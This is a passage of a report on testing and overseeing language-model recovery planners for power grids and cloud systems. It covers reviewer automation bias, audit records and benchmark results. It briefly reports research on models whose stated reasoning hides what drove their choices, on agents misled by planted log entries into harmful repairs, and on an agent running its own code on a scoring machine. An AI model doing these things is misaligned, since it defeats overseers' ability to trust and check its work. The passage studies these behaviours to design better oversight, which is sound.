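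Automating routine cases can also leave people responsible for the rare, difficult ones while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out. For power networks, I find this more convincing than Google's view of manual skills, because people still need those skills when communications fail and someone has to drive to the substation and work the switch by hand.

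### What reviewers miss

A reviewer protects the crew on L4 only by noticing when the planner is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them.

The most informative experiment for recovery planning is Microsoft's test of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts each sort 25 emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short justification, a control group worked without the agent, and a third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing the reason for that order. In each queue, Bono planted two emails that the agent misclassified with plausible justifications, one malicious and one harmless.

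| Agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Without the agent | With its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless, and correct | judged the email harmless | 65% | 86% |
| harmless, but wrong | missed the attack | 17% | 46% |
| malicious, and correct | judged the email malicious | 82% | 88% |
| malicious, but wrong | judged the email malicious | 48% | 54% |

Analysts mostly checked the agent's warnings, and the small differences in the last two rows could be chance. They questioned its "harmless" verdicts much less. This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that about 95% of those verdicts were correct, against 80% of the "malicious" ones. With the verdicts, an analyst judged about four more harmless emails correctly per queue and missed about 0.3 more attacks. A correct judgment earned one point for a harmless email and four for a malicious one, so the gain outweighed the loss.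 Bono concludes that analysts don't need to look at the emails the agent calls harmless.

A control room should draw the opposite conclusion, because no number of correct switching steps makes up for one live line with people on it. Here, "No crew on L4" is the equivalent of "harmless". A planner's reassurances therefore need a check that does not depend on the reviewer being suspicious, such as the phone call to the supervisor.

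People can also become overconfident when work passes an automatic check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of reading would have been enough.

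Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Programmers also seemed to become less vigilant soon after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so this is weak evidence that a run of good drafts can make reviewers less careful.

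Medical studies show that experts are affected too. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. According to the review, none of the studies it found directly tested whether fluent wording makes people more trusting. It plausibly does, but the evidence so far is about automated advice in general.

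The effect may be smaller in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not, and found the bias weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to check anything. However, Bono's participants were professionals doing familiar work for performance-based pay, and they still missed far more attacks when the agent reassured them.

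Advice that takes less effort to use is not always better. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model chat or an ordinary dashboard for three manufacturing tasks. The chat felt less demanding and was faster on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder, and neither interface was consistently more accurate. Fatigue is a further problem in a long incident. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, which did not involve language models, people who were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual were less likely to resolve conflicts the automation had missed.

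There seem to be no comparable experiments with nuclear or grid operators using language-model advice. *NuHF Claw* requires human approval when the estimated risk passes a threshold, but it uses a software model of human cognition in place of a real operator. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) offers a design that researchers could adapt. It put 92 people, mostly young and trained in chemical engineering, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and gave one of four equal groups an older kind of AI support. A similar test using language-model plans with planted errors is needed to measure how many bad switching steps a shift engineer would catch.

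### What makes a review real

Requiring a person to approve the plan is not enough. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on medical AI, cites recent work that lists four things the person needs: the knowledge to judge the advice, the mental space to think about it, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene.

The planner should state how long a decision can wait and what happens if nobody answers. For S7, if nobody answers, the switch stays open and the hospital stays on its generators. Silence should never count as approval. If there isn't enough time to read the plan carefully, the operator should use the fallback, because approval in a few seconds only shifts the blame to the person who gave it.

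**Evidence beside each step.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. A paragraph on why S7 is safe is therefore less useful than three facts, with their sources and times, that an engineer can check in under a minute: substation B carries 11 MW, its transformer is rated at 22 MW, and neither the maintenance database nor the tags show a permit on F1.

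The engineer should also see which alternatives the planner rejected and why. In this case, it rejected supplying all of F1 at once because the transformer would reach 23 MW. An engineer who knows the transformer can then question the limit that ruled this option out.

An engineer who doubts a plan must be able to reject it without first producing a better one. This requires a fallback that is acceptable for a while, and managers who don't treat each refusal as a delay the engineer must explain.

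*Trusting the Tool* also cites research finding that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. The control room could show the engineer the state record before the draft plan and ask which switches must stay open. An engineer who has already written "S9, because of L4" is unlikely to approve a draft that closes S9.

This matters most when the planner abstains and hands over a hard case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that went to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the AI's answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time, although the AI's help did not significantly change their accuracy across the 122 questions. A planner that abstains should therefore present the evidence first and give its preferred answer only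 on request.

Practice with feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Familiarity with the tasks could explain part of that rise.

### What the record has to contain

For investigators to reconstruct an incident, the audit trail needs nine parts:

- a snapshot of the system's state
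- the sources behind it
- the versions of the model, prompts and other software
- every candidate plan
- the result of each check
- the uncertainty flags
- the approvals and refusals
- the commands sent
- the observed effects

The snapshot has to be a copy. By the next day, someone will have corrected the L4 entry in the maintenance database, so a link to the database would no longer show the conflict that held up S9.

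The record should include versions because the same request can produce a different plan after an update. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends recording versions of the model, the software around it, the prompts, the method for selecting context, the tool permissions and the verifier, since otherwise nobody can diagnose a failure. For a recovery planner, the record should also include the version of the network model, which holds the equipment ratings.

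The record should link each number to the calculation that produced it. *PFAgent* does this for grid studies by logging the generated code, its output and any repairs, so a reader can trace each claim to a specific script and simulator call.

The record must also distinguish people from software. Google gives each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, and keeps an unchangeable record of its actions. If the planner used the shift engineer's login, nobody could later tell which of them had closed S7. Human actions are often harder to reconstruct than software actions. Google built a separate AI system to reconstruct what its engineers did during incidents from chat messages, notes and typed commands. A control room avoids much of that work by logging each phone call when it happens, including the name of the person who answered and what they confirmed.

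The record should also include rejected drafts, refusals and abstentions. If it lists only the plans that went ahead, an operator can't tell how often the planner was wrong.

### Why the model's reasons are not enough

Planners usually attach a reason to each step, and many also save the longer reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents to log this text and say that, together with a record of the commands, it makes every autonomous decision "fully auditable". The record of commands shows what the agent did, but the reasoning text is weaker evidence of why it did so, because a model can write a sensible reason that had little to do with its choice.

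In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what decided its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. The reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, which shows that it can leave out what decided the answer. Both models are old by late 2026, and the percentages may differ for newer ones.

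This gap could mislead an investigator. When Pasquini and colleagues deceived cloud agents with planted log entries, the agents justified the harmful repair with true details, so someone who read only their stated reasons might never look for the planted text. A model's stated intentions also don't reliably predict its actions. In the airline tests by He and colleagues, models departed from verified plans.

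The record should therefore be based on inputs, checks and actions. The model's reasons are worth keeping, labelled as its output, because they contain statements that people can test, such as "no permit covers F1". To find out what caused a choice, investigators can rerun the planner with one of the saved inputs changed. If the draft plan still holds S9 open after they remove the control-room tag for L4, the tag was probably not the reason, even if the planner's output cites it. They need to run each version several times because the model's output varies, and they can do so only if the exact model is still available.

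### Playbooks that software can read

If every planner writes its steps in its own format, each validator and log needs a translator. *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* mentions CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) among the efforts to give playbooks a formal, machine-readable form. CACAO is a standard for cybersecurity playbooks from the industry body OASIS, and its playbooks are written in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields.

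The file describes a workflow. Each step has an identifier, a type (such as an action, a condition, a loop or a set of parallel branches) and a link to the next step. An action step also includes the command, who or what carries it out, and the target. The command may be an instruction for a person, so a single playbook can combine software steps with phone calls. An author can sign the file digitally so that others can detect later changes.

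In this format, closing S7 could be an action step with S7 as its target and the control room carrying it out. A condition step before it would check for permits on F1. If the command failed, the workflow would continue at "check the position of S7". This failure branch can't serve as a rollback condition, because S8 can close as commanded and still overload the transformer. The playbook therefore needs another condition step that reads substation B's meter.

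A valid CACAO file can still contain an incorrect plan, such as one that closes S9 onto the crew. CACAO comes from cybersecurity and has no standard field for an uncertainty flag, so operators would have to agree on an extension. A playbook describes only the planned steps, so the log has to record separately what happened.

### The log entry for S7

The following invented entry covers the second step of the staged plan, after staff have opened S8.

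| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| State snapshot | 14:07: S7 and S9 open, S8 closed; transformer B at 11 MW, rated 22 MW; no permit on F1; L4 permit in conflict, so L4 treated as occupied |
| Sources | switch sensors; load meter; asset inventory (March); maintenance database; control-room tags |
| Versions | planner 3.1; model release 7; prompt 12; rule set 41; network model of 2 December |
| Candidate plans | A: close S7, then S9. B: close S7, supplying all of F1. C: open S8, close S7, wait, close S8, hold S9 open |
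| Check results | A rejected: permit on L4, and 32 MW at first. B rejected: 23 MW at first. C passed: 15.5 MW expected after this step |
| Flag | returning load estimated at 1.5 times normal; if the meter shows more than 15.8 MW, keep S8 open |
| Approval | A. Novak, shift engineer: opened the plan at 14:08; phoned the hospital at 14:10, which agreed to keep its generators ready; approved opening S8 and closing S7 at 14:12 |
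| Executed command | 14:14:20: S7 still open, S8 now open, transformer B at 11 MW, no permit on F1. 14:14:22: planner sent "close S7". 14:14:25: sensor showed S7 closed |
| Observed effect | 14:14:40: transformer B at 15.6 MW, other customers still at 11 MW; 14:16: hospital confirmed supply by phone |

The reading of 15.6 MW means the hospital section came back at about 1.53 times its normal load. That is close to the estimate and below the level at which S8 would have to stay open, so the engineer can use it when deciding about the homes.

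The entry also shows that Novak had the plan open for four minutes before approving it. This does not prove that Novak read it, since the programmers who missed defects spent nearly six minutes on their tasks. The call to the hospital is better evidence, because Novak had to think about what would happen if S7 opened again.

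## How well do these planners perform, and how should they be tested?

The log entry for S7 covers one switching step that went well. That is almost no evidence of how the planner would do in the next thousand outages, which is what an operator needs to know before relying on it. Researchers have tested such planners on thousands of incidents, mostly in cloud software, but the results are hard to compare because each team defines success differently.

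### What to measure

A plan can be safe but too late, or quick but impossible to carry out, so safety, feasibility and timeliness need separate measures.

The basic safety measure is the share of plans that violate at least one physical limit, permit or procedure. It should count plans rather than steps, because a plan with forty good steps and one fatal step has a violation rate of only 2.4% per step. A second measure is collateral damage, which Cai and colleagues used for cloud repairs.

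Severity matters as well. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, tested whether agents could find the pairs of line failures that would overload a grid most, and calculated

missed severity = (total severity of the dangerous cases the agent missed) / (total severity of all dangerous cases)

Suppose there are nine cases of severity 1 and one of severity 9. An agent that misses only the most severe case has missed a tenth of the cases but half of the total severity. A case also counts as missed if the agent listed it without running a calculation to support it. Weighting misses by severity suits overloads, but no reasonable weight converts a death into megawatts, so harm to people needs a separate count.

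Feasibility covers the share of steps that staff or equipment could carry out, the share whose prerequisites are met when the step is due, and the amount of service restored. Restored service needs to be measured again later. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) restarts a repaired service or triggers the fault again before accepting a repair, because some repairs disappear at the next restart.

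The best measure of timeliness is the share of incidents in which staff complete an acceptable plan before the deadline. The average completion time can hide missed deadlines. If 90 plans take 2 minutes each and 10 take 40 minutes each, the average is 5.8 minutes, but one plan in ten misses a ten-minute deadline.

Applied to the feeder incident, the measures disagree about which draft is better.

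| | "Close S7, then S9" | Staged plan for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Load reconnected | 14 of 14 MW | 8 of 14 MW |
| Switching operations the equipment can carry out | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Rules broken | L4 permit, transformer limit | none expected |
| Worst likely outcome | death of a crew member | homes lose supply a second time |

The dangerous draft reconnects more load and does it sooner. A test that scored only restored load and speed would prefer it.

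### What an average hides

Suppose planner X produces 99 perfect plans, each scoring 1, and one plan that energises L4 while the crew is on it, scoring 0. Every plan from planner Y keeps some homes waiting longer than necessary and scores 0.95. X has the higher average, 0.99, and the higher median.

Looking at the worst results helps, as it did in *FLARE*, where every model had a perfect median score. The worst 5% of X's plans average 0.80, which reveals the problem. But if X produced one fatal plan in a thousand, its worst 5% would average 0.98 and it would again look better than Y. Testers should therefore report and describe each catastrophic plan individually, and exclude it from any combined score.

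### Live tests on cloud software

These planners have been tested best on cloud software, because researchers can cheaply break a copy of it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) runs complete demonstration applications on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines, and injects faults ranging from a wrong port number to a failing disk. The agent submits a diagnosis, then tries to repair the running system. Another language model marks the diagnosis against nine questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Code then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

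Three agents tried each of the 90 problems three times with a limit of 30 minutes: Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and STRATUS, the repair system that undoes its failed attempts. They then repeated everything with noise, meaning short unrelated disturbances such as a component that crashes and recovers by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both | Both, with noise | Average time to repair |
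|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% | 11.7 min |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% | 12.9 min |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% | 6.3 min |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 22.5 min |

Noise lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 11 percentage points. The agents tended to accept the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and sometimes they found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it did not fit that explanation. Control room alarms can easily lead to the same mistake.

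Repairs worked in 22% to 62% of cases without a correct diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognized a familiar symptom and applied a familiar fix. At other times it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

Performance fell sharply on 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks, such as hardware faults and overloads that continue after their trigger is gone. Without noise, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28% of these runs, compared with 61% on problems taken from earlier benchmarks. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64% to 18%. When a disk was failing, neither agent proposed checking the disk. These figures are imprecise. With noise, Claude Code's result on the 13 problems rose to 49%, probably because there were so few problems and not because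 distractions helped.

Newer models do better, but they still fail often. Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 faults in three business applications, allowing an hour for each run. Code checks whether the service recovers under continuing traffic and whether the repair lasts without damaging data or changing anything outside its permitted scope. A run must pass both checks, which is the right way to treat a safety condition. The best setting, GPT-6 Astra with extra-high reasoning effort, passed 64% of its runs. Across all effort settings, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. For the eight models with five effort settings, going from the lowest to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44%, while the cost more than doubled.

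The failures that followed a correct repair are the most useful for recovery planning. In 1,638 runs the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% passed. About half of the 672 failures occurred only because the service had not recovered, for example because a backlog was still draining when the agent declared the work finished. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings that were already right. The plan for F1 similarly calls for waiting before anyone closes S8.

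### When faults overlap

In those tests, each agent works on one incident at a time and knows that something is wrong. Control room operators have neither advantage during a storm. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, at an increasing rate, so that about six are active at once and sometimes eleven. The agent gets no incident description. It runs every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to act. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the test software removes it.

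The score follows each fault through three stages:

Score = 100 · (1 − *d*/2) · average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

Here *a* is 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it named the right service and cause, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Otherwise each is 0. If the agent attempted a forbidden operation at any point, *d* is 1, which halves the score.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, and ran the nine that use a language model with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, listed in the table as the runbook, is a set of fixed rules. The last column compares the number of user requests that failed or were slow under each method with the number when nobody did anything.

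| Method | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired in time | Score | Degraded requests (no action = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 | 92% |
| Runbook | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 | 111% |
| Orbit, GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 | 99% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 | 86% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 | 81% |

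No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Orbit earned 25.9 points without repairing anything, so the score mostly measures how well a method interprets the alerts. The last column, which shows the effect on users, ranks the methods differently. Users fared best with Claude Code, which had no confirmed repairs, and worse with the runbook than with no action. Each figure averages only three applications, so some of this may be chance, but an operator should look at the effect on users before the total score.

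The penalty for forbidden operations is also too mild for physical equipment. A method that scored 41 and then tried to delete the application would keep about 20 points, more than several cautious methods scored. No method attempted such an operation in these tests.

Two runs in which a faulty software version called for a rollback show how much the order of attempted repairs matters. In one, Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service was healthy within another five. In the other, Claude Code correctly identified the affected service, which would have counted as a success if only diagnosis were scored. But it first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the safety software rejected. It reached the correct rollback at minute 52 of the run, and the test removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair had taken effect.

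The schedule partly explains the low repair rates. Confirmed repairs took a median of 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method, and most faults did not last that long. A simple agent using Kimi K2.5 handled 17% of faults from alert to repair in runs with five faults, 7% in runs with ten, and none in runs with about sixty. Other conditions also differed between those runs, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

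### Tests outside the cloud

For electricity, the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) reports the highest scores. It set agents 41 kinds of engineering task, including fault isolation and service restoration, and used code to recompute each answer. Codex with GPT-5.5 gave a feasible answer to 40 of the 41 public tasks and to all 41 newly generated ones. However, the networks have only a few nodes, so the tasks test whether an agent knows the method rather than whether it can handle a regional grid. Four cheaper models averaged between 0.66 and 0.93 out of 1 with one agent program and between 0.44 and 0.85 with another, so operators need to test the model and agent program together.

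The search task of Mylonas and colleagues is closer to a real study. There were 1,035 possible pairs of line failures, and the agent could check only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple script that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%, with far less variation. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads they found, although they had a tool for it. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) is a good test of choosing the right tool. The older DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly in 84% of 50 requests about connecting new equipment to a grid, but choosing a tool is only the first step towards a recovery plan.

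*AssetOpsBench* is a large public benchmark for industrial maintenance. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote its 141 public requests about chillers and air-handling units with the help of reliability engineers, using 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders. One request asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use in a week when the data show it switched off, and the right response is that the data are insufficient. A language model marks the answers for completeness, correct data and verified results. Another 162 requests are not public, including 15 about metro trains. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios, and agents fail mostly when they must count across documents, combine sources or follow unstated relationships between machines. Working out that L4 belongs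 to F2 requires following such a relationship.

There is little evidence from other sectors. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes one demonstration in which a model advised on the normal start-up of a nuclear test rig and suggested raising a control setting in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. It did not test recovery. For telecoms, Fu and colleagues list a benchmark with three tasks, run on a live 5G core network. There seem to be no comparable public benchmarks for waterworks or railway traffic control.

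### Playbooks, optimisers and people

The runbook in *SRE-Marathon* came second, ahead of every coding agent. The winner, Keep-agent, also uses fixed rules to group alerts. Each time it wakes, it calls a language model once to diagnose and plan. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent cost $0.72 per run, while the agents that investigated freely with the same model cost more than $4. The result is only moderate evidence for combining rules with a model, because Keep-agent with GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly less than the runbook.

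Where engineers can write the goal and the constraints as equations, an optimiser is hard to beat. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs*, Arka, Sakib and colleagues (2026) had a language model direct an optimiser that chooses the order for restoring grid sensors after a disaster. With 90% of the sensors out on a 57-node network, the combination needed 7.8% more steps than the optimiser alone and left 22% of runs incomplete. With 70% out, it matched the optimiser. A model without the optimiser needed 61% more steps or failed to finish. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old. A newer one would probably finish more often, but it could still at best match the optimiser, because the optimiser chooses the sensors.

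The model answered questions such as which zone had the poorest coverage. The reasons it gave for the restoration order agreed with a human-written reference in all eight steps compared. This suggests that a control room could let ordinary code run the optimiser and ask the model to explain the result.

On 25 test outages for each of three networks, Chowdhury and Li's planner restored 3% to 31% more priority-weighted load than a tree search that simulates possible sequences of actions. The gain was at most 7% in five of the six comparisons. They did not test an exact optimiser or report how much the results varied between outages.

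Direct comparisons with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench* (2026), in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. No equivalent result seems to exist for control-room teams, whether or not they use a planner.

A language model is therefore most useful when the evidence is free text, when staff want to question a plan, or when no playbook fits. In the feeder incident, for example, a script could find the best switching order, but it would not read a handwritten note in a maintenance ticket saying that the crew on L4 had asked for another hour. Of these three situations, the case for using a model is weakest when no playbook fits, because the agents in *SREGym* did worst on unfamiliar failures.

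### The time budget

A recovery plan has to fit a time budget that includes much more than the model's own work:

evidence + drafting + checking + approval + execution + confirmation ≤ time available − time the fallback needs

Suppose the hospital's generators have fuel for an hour and the fallback, bringing in a mobile generator, takes 40 minutes. The supply must then be back by 14:25, or someone must start the fallback. According to the log, the step took 11 minutes:

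| Stage | Clock time | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, drafting and checking | 14:05 to 14:08 | 3 min |
| Approval, including the call to the hospital | 14:08 to 14:12 | 4 min |
| Execution, including opening S8 | 14:12 to 14:14:25 | about 2.5 min |
| Confirmation by phone | to 14:16 | about 1.5 min |

The last three stages take 8 minutes, which leaves 12 for everything before approval. A faster model would save little, because the first stage took only 3 minutes. An engineer with doubts would have 9 minutes to spare.

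Planning time ranges from milliseconds to tens of minutes, depending on the method. *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026) compares two methods of sending out repair crews on a small network, neither of which uses a language model. An optimiser took 12 seconds for each new plan, and a trained neural network took 6 milliseconds. The planner by Vyas and colleagues took about 30 to 60 seconds. The planner by Chowdhury and Li took an average of 9 minutes for up to ten actions on the smallest network and 48 minutes for up to fifteen on the largest. Since it plans again after each action, the first action would be ready within one to three minutes. But if an engineer spent four minutes approving each of fifteen actions, approval would add an hour.

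### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a planner completes 60 test incidents without a dangerous plan. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the test supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 5%. For *n* clean runs, the upper bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

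| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a planner's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,750 runs with one failure. Sixty runs are too few to distinguish a perfect planner from one that fails once in 1,000 runs, because the second would have a 94% chance of passing all sixty.

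The runs must also be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. If the planner misreads the permit records in a certain way, it will probably do so each time it sees them. Statisticians estimate how many independent runs a set is worth with

effective runs = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *N* is the total, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The perfect score of 60 out of 60 in the mixing-module test by Vyas and colleagues came from about six conditions with ten runs each.

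| ρ | Effective runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

*Incident-Arena* has 3,000 runs but only 20 faults, so even if every run had passed, the upper bound on the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Repeating a fault shows how much a planner's answers vary, but it cannot replace testing on new scenarios.

Producing 3,000 simulated outages that differ in relevant ways is much harder than running the planner on them. At the $0.42 per outage that Chowdhury and Li report, 3,000 runs would cost about $1,300, and fifty machines could finish them in little more than a day. The result would still apply only to outages like the simulated ones.

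Testing known hazards takes far fewer runs than testing random outages. Suppose that 2% of outages involve a conflict between permit records, and that the planner makes a fatal mistake in half of those. Its overall failure rate is 1%, and it would still pass a test of 60 random outages 55% of the time. A test of 60 different permit conflicts would almost certainly expose the problem. If a planner handled all 60 correctly, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate in such conflicts is below 4.9%. Their contribution to the overall failure rate would then be below 0.1%, provided the 2% estimate is right. Operators still need to test random outages as well, because tests of known hazards don't cover the ones nobody has thought of.

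### A sequence of tests

Tests should begin with replayed incidents, where mistakes are harmless. The planner receives the records of a past outage with their original times, so that it has only the information staff could have had at each moment. Replays can show whether it finds the right evidence, names the right equipment and keeps S9 open, but not whether its plan would have worked, because the records follow what staff actually did. The model's training data may also have included a published account of the incident. Trashchenkov avoids a similar problem by generating new cases from a secret random number.

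In the next stage, engineers inject faults into a simulator or test installation, where the planner's actions change what happens next. These tests can show whether plans restore service, how much damage they do and whether they meet the deadline. Some runs should contain only false alarms, to check whether the planner leaves a healthy system alone. Fu and colleagues check that a known good repair passes each test and that doing nothing fails. They also closed a gap in an early version that had let an agent run its own code on the scoring machine.

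The scoring can be wrong too. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents correctly named the same faulty section of line but were marked as failing. The scoring code had an off-by-one error, and the reference solution contained the same error, so the two had always agreed. When every planner fails a task in the same way, engineers should recheck the task by hand.

Next, engineers repeat the same faults with one input changed. They might freeze substation B's meter at 11 MW, mark the L4 permit as closed, or plant a forged note in a ticket. Since nothing else differs, a change in the plan shows how much the planner depends on that input. The planner passes if it abstains or the dangerous step stays blocked. This stage tests specific weaknesses thoroughly but does not measure how often bad data occur in practice.

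Exercises with shift engineers can then show whether people catch the planner's mistakes and whether the whole process gets faster. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, should use only the playbook, and the other half should use the planner too, with errors planted in some of its drafts. The samples will be small. If 20 engineers with the planner each face two planted errors and catch all 40, the upper bound on the rate of missed errors is still about 7%, and it is higher if some engineers are consistently more careful than others.

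Finally, the planner can run alongside live operations, drafting a plan for each outage that staff see only afterwards. This can show whether the data links work, how long drafting takes during a severe outage, how often the planner abstains, and whether real outages resemble the simulated ones. When a draft differs from what staff did, experts have to judge which was better, because nobody can observe what would have happened if staff had followed the draft.

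A control room with 20 serious outages a year would need three years of silent running to collect 60, and the supplier will probably replace the model several times in that period. Data collection should therefore start early, alongside the first replays. If the control room saves the full inputs from every outage, it can replay them all whenever the model changes.

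## What happens in live operation, and what do the rules require?

While control room staff are still collecting data on their own outages, they can learn from organisations that already use language models every day. On power grids, these models mostly search documents and review planned work, and people decide what to switch. But some cloud companies let agents change live services.

### Advice on the grid, execution in the cloud

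The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's transmission grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. As coordinator, it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service, and another 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing one day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours in total. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes the language-model agents that CAISO now uses to help the analysts. Khuhro works for OATI, the software company that built the agents with CAISO.

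Every night, the agents analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. They check each request's effect on the network model and the market, compare it with past outages, and flag anything unusual. One agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and another monitors critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers can see the evidence behind every recommendation, and they make the final decision.

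This is routine use, but the advice concerns planned outages, some of which staff begin preparing 90 to 120 days ahead, while a recovery planner has minutes. The published figures also measure speed rather than accuracy, and Khuhro does not report how often the model misses critical events. When an audience member asked how to test for such misses, the panel of grid specialists recommended comparing the model's output with that of classical methods and keeping people involved.

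The panel also covered work closer to recovery but further from daily use. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that call ordinary power-flow solvers, look for overloads, and test a recommended action against further equipment failures. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, includes restoration in its vision of a future control room, which keeps a person in the loop and preserves manual control. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how machine learning in general can give Texas grid operators recommendations in real time.

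Utilities that deliver power to customers mostly use AI for tasks other than operating grid equipment. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive for *AI in the Power Sector* that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) also lists demand forecasting and deciding which maintenance to do first. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) announced in November 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would get a generative AI tool for searching plant documents.

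| Use | Stage | What the software does |
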